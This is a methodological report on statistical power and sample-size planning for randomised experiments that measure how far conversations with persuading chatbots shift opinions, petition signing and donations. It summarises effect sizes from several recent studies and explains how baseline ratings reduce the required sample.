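# Statistical power to detect small persuasion effects from conversations with chatbots

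## What is measured, and what does statistical power mean?

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect is real. Researchers calculate it before an experiment to work out how many people to recruit. This calculation is important in research on persuasion by chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT that use large language models to converse with users) because the effects vary so much in size. One conversation may move opinion by more than ten points on a 100-point scale and another by a fraction of a point. An experiment that easily detects a ten-point shift can be far too small to detect a one-point shift reliably.

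### The experiment

Suppose 400 adults each read a statement about public policy and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to two groups of 200, called arms. In the treatment arm, people chat for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement. In the control arm, they chat about something unrelated or don't chat at all. Then everyone rates the statement again.

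Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used broadly this design in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. In their work and in the rest of this report, the persuasive effect is the difference in mean opinion, measured after the conversation, between people who talked with a persuading chatbot and the comparison group. It is measured in points, each one hundredth of the opinion scale. For yes-or-no outcomes, a point is one percentage point. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people whether they would sign a real petition. In their second study, the share who signed was 19.7 points higher after a persuading conversation than after a chat with an AI on a neutral topic.

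Why bother with a control arm, when everyone has given a rating before and after? Because opinions also move without any persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave all of their 1,500 participants a persuading chatbot and varied only what people learned about it beforehand. Among those who received no such disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points between the two ratings. That figure is a change over time, and some of it might have come about with no arguments at all, since people answer a repeated question differently or give the answer they think the researchers want. (For the authors' own question, how far disclosure weakens persuasion, comparing their three groups is perfectly sound.)

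The problem gets worse when the chatbot chooses its side based on the person's first answer. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a chatbot that supported a claim if the person had rated it 50 or lower and opposed it otherwise. Someone who rated a claim 70 on a whim may well rate it 64 the second time, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute those six points to the chatbot. The control group rated a claim in the same way but discussed a topic such as whether dogs are better than cats. Its ratings should drift back just as much, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the drift.

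### Noise

People disagree about policy whether or not they have talked to a chatbot, and this variation makes the chatbot's effect harder to detect. The standard deviation, written σ, is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average rating. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report standard deviations of 25.7 points before the conversation and 27.1 after it. The invented examples below use σ = 20. This is too low for raw ratings, but close to what remains of 27.1 if each person's earlier opinion accounts for 45 percent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed that percentage when they planned their study.

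An average over many people is steadier than one person's rating. If n people sit in each arm, the variance of each arm's mean is σ²/n. Subtracting one mean from the other adds the two variances, which gives 2σ²/n. With N people altogether and half of them in each arm, n is N/2, so the variance of the difference is 4σ²/N. Its square root is the standard error:

standard error = 2σ/√N

The standard error describes how far the measured difference would typically be from the true one if researchers repeated the experiment with new people. For 400 people and σ = 20, it is 2 points. A measured effect of 3 points could then easily come from a true effect of 1 point or 5 points.

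### False alarms and missed effects

Researchers need a rule for when to report an effect. The significance level, α, is the highest probability they accept of reporting an effect when there is none, and social scientists usually set it at 5 percent. With hundreds of people, the measured difference very closely follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, even if the individual ratings do not. When the true effect is zero, 95 percent of measured differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero. In a two-sided test, which checks for shifts in either direction, researchers therefore report an effect only when the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the experiment with 400 people, that threshold is 3.92 points.

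If the true effect is 4 points, the measured differences centre on 4, just above the threshold. About 52 percent of them exceed it, so the power is about 52 percent. Power falls to about 17 percent for a true effect of 2 points and about 8 percent for 1 point, which is only slightly above the 5 percent chance of a significant result when the chatbot has no effect.

A study therefore has a different power for each possible effect size. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) define power as a "pre-study probability", which describes how often a design would succeed over many repetitions. They similarly distinguish α, which researchers fix in advance, from the P value, which researchers compute from the data. The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if there were no effect and every other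 assumption of the test held.

These definitions are easy to mix up. *Power calculation for causal inference in social science* (Djimeu and Houndolo, 2016), a manual for people who evaluate development programmes, at one point describes power as the probability of correctly concluding that an intervention has no significant effect. That is the probability of avoiding a false alarm, not power. The manual's formulas are still the standard ones.

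The conventional target for power is 80 percent. Cohen (1992) based his widely used sample-size tables on that figure, and J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes, gives 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level as typical. This is a fairly modest standard. Greenland and colleagues point out that if two independent studies each have 80 percent power and the effect is real, both will detect it only 64 percent of the time. In another 32 percent of cases only one will, and the results will seem to contradict each other.

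A power calculation can also start from the number of people in a study and find the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect the study would detect with a stated power, usually 80 percent. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, recommended this as a simple way to report what an experiment can detect.

### The sample-size formula

Both requirements, few false alarms and few misses, can be expressed in standard errors. The threshold lies 1.96 standard errors above zero. For 80 percent power, 80 percent of the measured differences must land above it. These differences are normally distributed around the true effect, δ, and 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. δ must therefore lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero.

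This gives the minimum detectable effect at once: 2.80 × 2σ/√N. For 400 people and σ = 20 it is 5.6 points. Solving for N instead gives the sample size:

N = 4(z₁₋α/₂ + z_power)²σ²/δ²

Here z₁₋α/₂ stands for the 1.96 and z_power for the 0.84. The squared bracket is 7.85, four times that is 31.4, and the rule for a two-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power becomes

N ≈ 31.4σ²/δ²

The derivation leaves out the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which is negligible at this power. It also assumes that the researchers test once, at the sample size they chose beforehand.

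The 4 comes from the even split between the arms. J-PAL's general formula has 1/(P(1−P)) in its place, where P is the share of people in the treatment arm. This term is smallest when P = ½. With 80 percent of people in one arm and 20 percent in the other, it rises to 6.25, so the study needs 56 percent more people for the same power. An uneven split can still be worthwhile when one arm costs much more per person than the other.

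Raising power from 80 to 90 percent increases the smallest detectable effect from 2.80 to 3.24 standard errors, so detecting the same effect requires a sample about a third larger.

The required sample size grows with the square of σ, so using the raw spread of 27.1 points instead of 20 multiplies the sample by about 1.8. Yes/no outcomes are noisier still. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, their standard deviation is about 0.5, or 50 points, when between 30 and 70 percent of people say yes. Detecting a shift of a given number of points then takes 6.25 times as many people as with σ = 20.

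Readers can check a published power calculation by running the formula backwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned for 1,500 people in three groups, so about 500 in each of the two groups being compared. They assumed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the 45 percent mentioned above, and a stricter α of 2.5 percent. The standard error is then √0.55 × √(2/500), or 0.047 standard deviations, which makes the difference 4.26 standard errors. Subtracting the threshold of 2.24 leaves 2.02, which corresponds to a power of 97.8 percent in a normal table, the same figure they report.

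### Why small effects are so expensive

The effect sits in the denominator, and it too is squared. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. An effect half as large needs a standard error half as large. With σ = 20 and 80 percent power, rounded up to equal arms:

| True effect δ | Standard error needed (two-sided) | People, two-sided 5% test | People, one-sided 5% test |
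|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1.43 | 786 | 620 |
| 2 points | 0.71 | 3,140 | 2,474 |
| 1 point | 0.36 | 12,560 | 9,894 |

Under a rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, which J-PAL repeats with some reservations, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small. With σ = 20, that is 4 points, the effect in the table that requires the fewest participants. Detecting an effect of 1 point, or 0.05 standard deviations, requires sixteen times as many.

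Anything that dilutes the effect increases the required sample size in the same way. If only half of the treatment arm talks to the chatbot, and nobody in the control arm does, the average difference between the arms is half as large, so the sample has to be four times as big to keep the same power.

The last column belongs to a test that looks for a shift in one direction only, towards the position the chatbot argues for. All of the 5 percent then lies on one side, the threshold drops from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors, and the sum of the two distances is 2.49. Its square is 6.18 in place of 7.85, so

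N ≈ 24.7σ²/δ²

which saves about 21 percent of the participants. Djimeu and Houndolo warn that a one-sided test needs a justification from prior knowledge about the direction of the effect, and that a wish for a smaller sample is not one. A chatbot with instructions to argue for one side seems a reasonable case. The cost is that if the conversation backfires and drives people away, a one-sided test treats the result like no effect at all. Other one-sided tests, including those that let researchers look at the data as they come in, have to be compared with the 6.18, since a comparison with 7.85 would flatter them.

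### One person, one conversation

N is the number of people, each measured after one conversation, not the number of messages or ratings. Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after every message from the chatbot. Repeated ratings show how an opinion changes during a conversation, but they add much less information than ratings from the same number of new people, because a person's successive answers are similar. A standard correction, which J-PAL gives for people in the same village or school, multiplies the required number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. For ten ratings from one person with a correlation of 0.8 (an invented value), the factor is 8.2, so the ten ratings provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

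The effect is also measured per conversation, so it does not show whether a second conversation adds as much as the first, or whether either shift lasts.

The effect is an average, which may not describe anyone. When Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people by the course of their ratings, 44 had moved by about 4 points on average and 40 by about 44. The mean over all of them is 23 points, which is typical of neither group. The exact split deserves little weight because the sample is small, the figures are changes over time with no control group subtracted, and the sorting method divides people into groups whether or not a natural gap exists. It is easier to believe the general pattern that some people move a lot while many hardly move.

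An average persuasive effect of 1 point can arise because everyone moves by 1 point, or because one person in forty moves by 40 and the rest don't move. The difference matters a great deal to a campaign or a regulator, but it barely changes the test. The few large shifts slightly increase the spread of the treatment arm, which raises the required sample from about 12,560 people to about 13,170 when σ = 20. A comparison of means with that many people would detect the effect in either case, but would not show which had happened.

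## How large are the effects that experiments have measured?

The sample-size formula requires a guess at the effect, and guessing too high leaves a study with too little power. If researchers plan for 80 percent power to detect 9.4 points and the true effect is 3 points, that effect lies 0.89 standard errors from zero instead of the planned 2.80, and the power is about 14 percent. A good guess comes from an experiment that resembles the planned one. Measured effects range from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the chatbot's instructions, the comparison group, the topic and how long the researchers waited before asking participants again.

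Nearly all the useful estimates date from the end of 2024 or later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed up after two months.

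Other early studies disagreed about whether a conversation persuades better than a written message and whether it helps to give the chatbot personal information about its partner. Lisa Argyle and colleagues saw no clear advantage for conversation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues stressed how powerful personal information could be, while Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found little sign that it helped. Larger experiments later put the advantage of conversation at about 3 points and that of personal information at about 0.4 points, so it is unsurprising that small studies disagreed.

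### A persuading chatbot against a neutral control

The broadest estimates come from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 language models on 707 political positions. They report almost 77,000 participants, but this total counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. The researchers measured each person's opinion on an issue with three questions, and the conversations lasted two to ten rounds of messages. The average persuasive effect across all conditions was 9.4 points.

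The effects varied a lot between models. The smallest model, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had an effect of 1.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 2.5. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate and contains every true effect that a two-sided 5 percent test would not reject. In the third experiment, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points (7.8 to 9.4) and the March 2025 version 11.8 points (11.0 to 12.6). The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference presumably comes from OpenAI's later training. A planner can't safely assume that two versions of a model will have the same effect, even when the product name stays the same.

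Small models can also catch up with larger ones. In a preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that they trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade best and had it choose among at least a dozen drafts at every turn. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9.

Instructions made less difference. Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, and those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Giving chatbots personal information about the people they talked to added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), less than half the smallest effect in the earlier table of sample sizes. Researchers who want to know which of two chatbots persuades better have to plan for differences like these, which are much harder to detect than an effect of 9.4 points.

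Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how large the effect can get when conditions most favour the chatbot. They fitted a statistical model that predicted opinion change for each combination of language model, training, instructions and personal information. Among the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the measured effect was 15.9 points. Each prediction came from a version of the statistical model fitted to other conversations, so a conversation's own result didn't affect whether it was selected. However, 500 conversations is a small sample. If σ is 20 and the control group is much larger, the standard error is 20/√500, or 0.9 points, and the confidence interval extends about 1.8 points either way.

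Measured effects also depend on who participates. Among people who disagreed with the chatbot's position at the start, the average effect was 15.2 points, and the most persuasive combinations reached 26.1. Effects are larger in this group partly because someone who already rates a statement 95 out of 100 can't rise by more than 5 points. Researchers who recruit only opponents will find an effect more easily, but their results will apply only to opponents.

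Hackenburg and colleagues found even larger effects in a 2026 comparison with human experts. They randomly matched people in the UK with either a chatbot or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In the first two experiments, the AI persuaders moved opinion by 13.9 points on average, compared with 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1) for ordinary members of the public and 8.3 points (6.8 to 9.7) for debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

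Better models may explain some of the rise from 9.4 to 13.9 points. But all the chatbots in the newer experiments also used the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in 2025, and the conversations were longer, with a median of 14 minutes against an earlier average of nine. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, so an experiment on randomly chosen issues would probably find a smaller effect.

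When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at roughly the speed of a human writer, its effect fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5).

### Two chatbots on opposite sides

Some experiments compare two persuaders with each other. The best-known is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (December 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or one that argued for Kamala Harris. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They rated their preference from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump, and after the conversation the two groups differed by 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7).

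This 2.9 is not comparable with the 9.4 above because it combines two effects. It is the number of points the pro-Trump chatbot moves people towards Trump plus the number the pro-Harris chatbot moves them towards Harris, each compared with a neutral chat. If both chatbots are equally persuasive, each has an effect of only about 1.4 points. If one has no effect, the other accounts for the full 2.9, and if one backfires, the other's effect is larger than 2.9. Without a neutral group, we can't tell which of these is the case.

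Confusing the two kinds of contrast can leave a study underpowered. A researcher might take 2.9 points as the effect against a neutral control and recruit enough people to detect it with 80 percent power. If the true effect is half as large, the study has only about 29 percent power. A researcher who only wants to know whether such chatbots move opinion at all can instead compare two equally persuasive chatbots that argue opposite sides. Compared with using a neutral control, this doubles the expected difference and cuts the required sample to a quarter.

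Lin and colleagues measured much larger differences between opposed chatbots before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. When the chatbots were free to use facts, the difference was 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) in an experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) in one with 2,118 Poles. When they were told to avoid facts and evidence, it was only about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. The larger differences correspond to about 5 points per chatbot if the two sides were equally persuasive.

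A plausible reason for the small American contrast is that most Americans had long since made up their minds about Trump and Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which information about less familiar candidates persuaded voters more easily, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The largest contrast came from a less familiar question. Lin and colleagues also asked roughly 500 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic substances. Among the 193 without an extreme opinion, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) more favourable to the measure than those whose chatbot argued for a no vote.

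For people with strong opinions, the researchers used a control group instead, so these results measure the effect of a single persuader. The 99 strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure (6.0 to 23.7), and the 209 strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it (2.3 to 8.9). Halving a contrast between opposed chatbots may therefore be misleading, because one side can be easier to argue than the other. But the evidence for such an imbalance is thin here, because the gap between 14.8 and 5.6 is about 1.96 standard errors, almost exactly the threshold for significance.

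### Opinions and actions

Researchers studying behaviour can't take their expected effect size from a study of opinions. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study (8,000 responses) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 responses). Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standardised units in the second study, which would be small by Cohen's rule of thumb, while the effect on signing was among the largest in this literature.

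Conversations with AI also increased donations. In the last of the experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. People who talked with an AI that tried to persuade them gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group (16.6 to 26.0). Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6).

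The chatbots that changed opinions most did not reliably collect the most signatures. In the first petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the effects on opinion and on signing across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second study, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18. These results are weak evidence on their own, because with 15 combinations a correlation of 0.05 has a confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and noise in the estimated effects pulls the measured correlation towards zero.

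A more convincing finding is that the fact-heavy instructions were among the best at changing opinions in the second study, yet produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. The extra signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mainly among those who had not. A chatbot can apparently get sympathisers to act even when their opinions have little room to change.

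### What is left after a month

All the opinion effects so far come from ratings people gave straight after the conversation. In the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later. Among those who answered both times, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points (2.1 to 4.2) in one set of conversations and from 9.0 to 3.8 points (2.9 to 4.6) in another, so 36 and 42 percent of the original effects remained, respectively.

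The same follow-up included people who had only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. The message's effect fell less steeply, from 6.1 to 3.0 points (1.5 to 4.5). The conversation's effect was initially about 3 points larger than the message's, but a month later the difference had almost disappeared. The estimate of how much the difference shrank is imprecise (0.5 to 5.2 points), but a planner interested in lasting change should not assume that conversations will keep their advantage.

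In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, the team that had tested human experts, obtained new ratings from 2,782 of their participants after a longer gap of five to ten months. The AI persuaders' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Its models and topics also differ from those of 2025, so the two sets of results don't form a single decay curve. With the same noise, detecting the later effect of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting the original 12.9.

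Lin and colleagues measured persistence by contacting their American participants again more than a month later and using each person's immediate change of opinion to predict how much change remained. The slope was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), which they interpret as about a third of the effect remaining.

The researchers showed with simulations that this method is more sensitive than comparing the two groups again, but the simulations assume that the whole immediate change comes from the treatment. The slope would also be positive if the conversation made people think about the election, whichever chatbot they had, and they then stuck to their new view. Comparing the pro-Trump and pro-Harris groups directly avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26 percent of the original difference remained, about 0.75 points, which was not significant. Since the original difference was only 2.9 points and 16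 percent of participants did not return, the experiment had little chance of detecting what was left.

### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one that has not been instructed to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the experiment closest to this situation. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned three quarters of them to discuss policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner. The remaining quarter talked to a model about travel.

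About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. But Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those in experiments where researchers instruct chatbots to persuade.

They report that individual opinions on US policy questions changed by an average of 0.94 on a 0–10 scale, regardless of direction. This is 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, which matches the average effect in the 2025 persuasion experiments only by coincidence. If half the participants moved up by 9.4 points and the other half moved down by 9.4, the average size of the changes would be 9.4 points, but the persuasive effect would be zero. Inconsistent answers alone could produce such a figure. If the difference between a person's two ratings is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, its average size is 9.4 points.

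Persuasion is also harder to measure when a chatbot has no assigned side, because nobody has specified which position people would be persuaded towards. A model might move people towards one proposal and away from another, and these shifts would cancel out in an overall average. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which direction to test on each question, for example the one they suspect the model's answers tend to support.

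Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with the change in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses policy with the help of balanced briefing material. The two were positively related, while the travel group showed no evidence of such a relationship, so the conversations did have some systematic influence. However, this result doesn't provide an effect size in points for a power calculation.

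### Which effect should a planner assume?

On policy issues, it is reasonable to assume an effect of 9 or 10 points for a conversation of about ten minutes with a current model instructed to argue from facts, compared with a neutral control group. The largest effects these experiments have found on opinions in a general sample are close to 16 points. For an election between well-known candidates, 1 or 2 points per chatbot is more realistic. If opinion is measured a month later, 3 or 4 points is a reasonable assumption. A study that compares two persuading chatbots may need to detect a difference of less than 1 point.

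These numbers probably overstate the effect of an ordinary conversation. Participants were paid to discuss politics at some length with a system set up to persuade them. Outside an experiment, the topic may come up only in passing, and the chatbot may present both sides. An effect of 1 point or less seems plausible in that setting, although this is a judgement and not an estimate from data. Many conversations might add up to a larger effect, but the experiments here mostly measured the effect of one. The safest approach is to plan a study to detect the smallest shift that would matter in practice.

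The confidence intervals cover only chance variation among the people in the study, so they don't show how well any of these figures will hold outside it. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Weighting the sample to match the UK census by age, sex and education barely changed the results, but weighting can't represent people who would never agree to such a conversation.

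| Source | Comparison | Sample | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Average persuading chatbot and control | 76,977 participants, some repeated | 9.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Most persuasive combinations and control | 500 persuasive conversations | 15.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o and control, one month later | Part of the first experiment | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) and 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) |
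| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Persuading chatbot with and without personal information | All three experiments | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human experts | Fact-heavy chatbot and neutral chat | 8,036 conversations | 13.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human experts | The same, 5 to 10 months later | 2,782 people, including those with human persuaders | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
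| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human experts | Share of a £1 bonus donated, AI and neutral chat | 2,888 people, including those with fundraisers | 21.3 (16.6 to 26.0) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, petitions | Share signing, persuading chatbot and neutral chat | 8,000 and 9,950 responses | 12.8 and 19.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts | Persuading chatbot and control, strong opponents | 99 people | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
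| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts | Two opposed chatbots, no extreme opinion | 193 people | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Two opposed chatbots | 2,306 people | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | Two opposed chatbots using facts | 1,530 people, all strategies | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Two opposed chatbots using facts | 2,118 people, all strategies | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |

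## How much does asking for people's opinion beforehand reduce the sample?

Researchers have to guess two quantities in the sample-size formula, the effect δ and the standard deviation σ. They can do little about δ, but they can make σ much smaller by asking for people's opinion before the conversation. Most of the spread in the later ratings exists because people already disagreed before the conversation, and baseline adjustment uses the first rating to remove this part of the spread from the comparison.

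R² is the share of the variance in the later ratings that the earlier ratings explain. The unexplained share is 1 − R², so the residual standard deviation is the raw one multiplied by √(1 − R²). The sample-size formula squares it, so the square root disappears:

N ≈ 31.4(1 − R²)σ²/δ²

σ is the raw standard deviation. If the first rating explains 45 percent of the variance, the study needs 55 percent as many people as it would without that rating, and if it explains 90 percent, the study needs 10 percent as many.

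### Regression or change scores

The simplest way to use the first rating is to subtract it from the second and compare the average change between the two arms. Regression adjustment instead fits a line that predicts the second rating from the first, then compares how far each arm's ratings fall above or below that line on average.

Suppose ratings average 50 on both occasions, with the same spread, and the correlation ρ between a person's two ratings is 0.67, so that R² = ρ² = 0.45. Someone who starts at 80, 30 points above the average, will typically end up only 0.67 × 30 = 20 points above it, at 70, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The regression line predicts this 70, while a change score in effect predicts 80 and so corrects too much for the first rating.

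The variance of a change score is 2(1 − ρ)σ², and the variance left after regression adjustment is (1 − ρ²)σ². With ρ = 0.67 these are 0.66σ² and 0.55σ², so a study that uses change scores needs about 20 percent more people than one that uses regression adjustment. If ρ is below 0.5, change scores are noisier than the second rating alone. In a large experiment, regression adjustment doesn't add noise in this way. The two methods are almost equally precise when ρ is close to 1.

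Researchers should adjust only for things they measured before the conversation. The number of messages a person sends, for example, may depend on how persuasive the chatbot is, so adjusting for it could distort the estimated effect.

### The noise in three election experiments

Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating in their election experiments, and their supplement contains enough detail to work out the noise. In the US experiment, the standard error of the difference between the two chatbots was 0.439 points, with 2,306 people and an R² of 0.938. Turning the standard-error formula around gives, for arms of equal size:

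residual standard deviation = 0.439 × √2,306 / 2 ≈ 10.5 points

Dividing by √(1 − 0.938) gives a raw standard deviation of about 42 points. Adjustment therefore cuts the required sample by a factor of 1/0.062, or about 16. (A published R² also includes the variance that the treatment explains, but here that is only about 0.1 percent.)

Without the first rating, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points. The difference of 2.9 points between the two groups would have been 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. Lin and colleagues would have needed about 37,000 people to reach the same precision without that rating.

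In Canada and Poland, the standard errors of the main effects, 1.287 and 1.664, apply to chatbots that were free to use facts and had the standard instructions. The right N for the same calculation is therefore the number of people who talked to those chatbots (766 in Canada and 523 in Poland), not the number in the full experiments (1,530 and 2,118).

| Experiment | People | Standard error | R² | Residual standard deviation | Raw standard deviation | Sample reduced by a factor of |
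|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 0.439 | 0.938 | 10.5 | 42 | 16 |
| Canada | 766 | 1.287 | 0.791 | 18 | 39 | 4.8 |
| Poland | 523 | 1.664 | 0.745 | 19 | 38 | 3.9 |

The raw spreads are similar in the three countries, but detecting the same difference takes about three times as many people in Canada or Poland as in the United States. When R² is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the required sample. For example, a fall from 0.938 to 0.90 would increase the required sample by 61 percent.

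Candidate preference is so predictable in the US partly because of polarisation. If half the participants chose 0 and half chose 100, the standard deviation would be 50, so a value of 42 means that most people gave ratings near one end or the other. Knowing which end a person started at is therefore enough to predict their second rating well. But the Canadian and Polish ratings were almost as spread out, so Americans must also have been more likely to give the same rating again.

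The first rating may have predicted the second less well in Canada and Poland because fewer people there planned to vote for one of the two candidates on the scale. According to the supplement, about 90 percent of the Americans said after the conversation that they would vote for Harris or Trump. About 80 percent of the Canadians chose one of the two candidates on their scale, as did only about half of the Poles for the first round of their election. Someone who prefers a third candidate has no obvious place on a scale between the other two and may pick a different number a few minutes later. The chatbots in Canada and Poland also changed opinions more, and if some people changed their opinions much more than others, this added variance that the first rating could not explain.

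The American participants were not unusually consistent on every question. When Lin and colleagues asked the same people how much they trusted AI, R² was 0.733 and the residual standard deviation was nearly 16 points. The residual standard deviation was also about 16 points, down from a raw value of 50, for the yes-or-no question of whether they would vote for Harris. Detecting a shift of a given size takes about 2.3 times as many people with the vote question as with the preference rating.

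R² can be low even when a study isn't especially noisy. Among the strong opponents of the Massachusetts ballot measure, it was just 0.095, mainly because they had all started near the bottom of the scale, so their first ratings hardly differed. Their residual standard deviation was about 22 points, not much more than in Poland. The residual standard deviation determines how many people a study needs after asking for opinions beforehand, while R² measures the proportion by which asking reduced that number.

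For policy opinions, the 20 points used in the earlier examples are a more cautious guess than the American 10.5. A researcher who plans for 10.5 when the true figure is 20 will recruit just over a quarter of the people needed.

### Asking several questions

Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three questions about each issue, which reduces random error. Suppose a single question has a standard deviation of 27 points, and that 500 of its variance of 729 comes from real differences of opinion and 229 from random error (both numbers are invented). If opinions stay the same, the correlation between people's first and second ratings is 500/729, or 0.69. R² is then 0.47 and the residual standard deviation is 19.7 points.

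Averaging the answers to three questions with independent errors cuts the error variance to 76. The correlation rises to 0.87 and R² to 0.75, while the residual standard deviation falls to 11.9. The study needs 2.7 times fewer people than with a single question, because the measurements before and after the conversation are both more precise.

The actual gain is probably smaller, because a person who misreads one statement may misread the next, and extra questions can't average out real differences in how much the conversation changes people's opinions. Still, asking two more questions takes a few seconds and is cheaper than recruiting twice as many people.

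Careless answers add noise as well. When Lin and colleagues left out 65 Americans who failed an attention check, the standard error fell from 0.439 to 0.432, even though the sample was smaller.

### Does the first question change the later answer?

People who have just given a rating may stick to it to seem consistent, which would shrink the measured effect. The first question may also reveal what the study is about, and participants who then try to please the researchers would probably make the effect look larger.

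Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested these worries in six studies in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. Designs with repeated measurements tended to give the same results as the usual design, but with much better precision. Many researchers have since cited the paper to justify asking for opinions twice.

*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) is a much larger replication, in which 13,163 Americans each took six short survey experiments. Two of each person's experiments, chosen at random, measured opinion only once. Measuring it twice reduced the effect in 16 of 18 comparisons, by 20 percent on average (11.5 to 28.5), and reduced the standard error by a median of 49 percent. Clifford and colleagues had about a tenth as many observations, so they could easily have missed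 a bias of this size.

The figure of 49 percent is too optimistic for chatbot studies. In half of the experiments, the people who answered twice saw both versions of a question, for example one about "welfare" and one about "assistance to the poor". This design reduces the required sample more, but it is poorly suited to studying persuasion because the first treatment may still be affecting people when the second begins. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the resulting bias is half the difference in carryover between the two orders, however large the sample. If the full effect of a persuasive conversation lasted through a neutral one afterwards, the estimate would be half the true effect.

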